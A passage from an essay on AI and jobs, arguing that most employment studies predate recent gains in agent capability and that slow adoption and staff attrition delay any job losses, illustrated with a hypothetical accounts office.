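| Danish workplaces | December 2024 |
| American counts by occupation | May 2025 |
| American unemployment claims | October 2025 |
| ADP payrolls | June 2026 |

The best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Except for the payroll study, all the research in the table ends before nearly all of that improvement. The Danish result covers the effect of two years of chatbots on office employment, so it can't be used to predict the effect of agents that operate a ledger.

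The same mismatch weakens the case that AI caused the early declines. On the GDPval tasks, a professional who tried GPT-4o first in 2024 would have worked more slowly than one who worked without it. An employer who stopped hiring junior staff in early 2023 would have had an even weaker model to replace them with.

Adoption adds a further delay. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, and another 28% expect to within six months, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. Suppose the accounts office connects an AI to its ledger in December 2026 and does not replace clerks who leave. If one leaves every six months, the office would still have eight clerks at the end of 2027 and would not be down to three until the middle of 2030.
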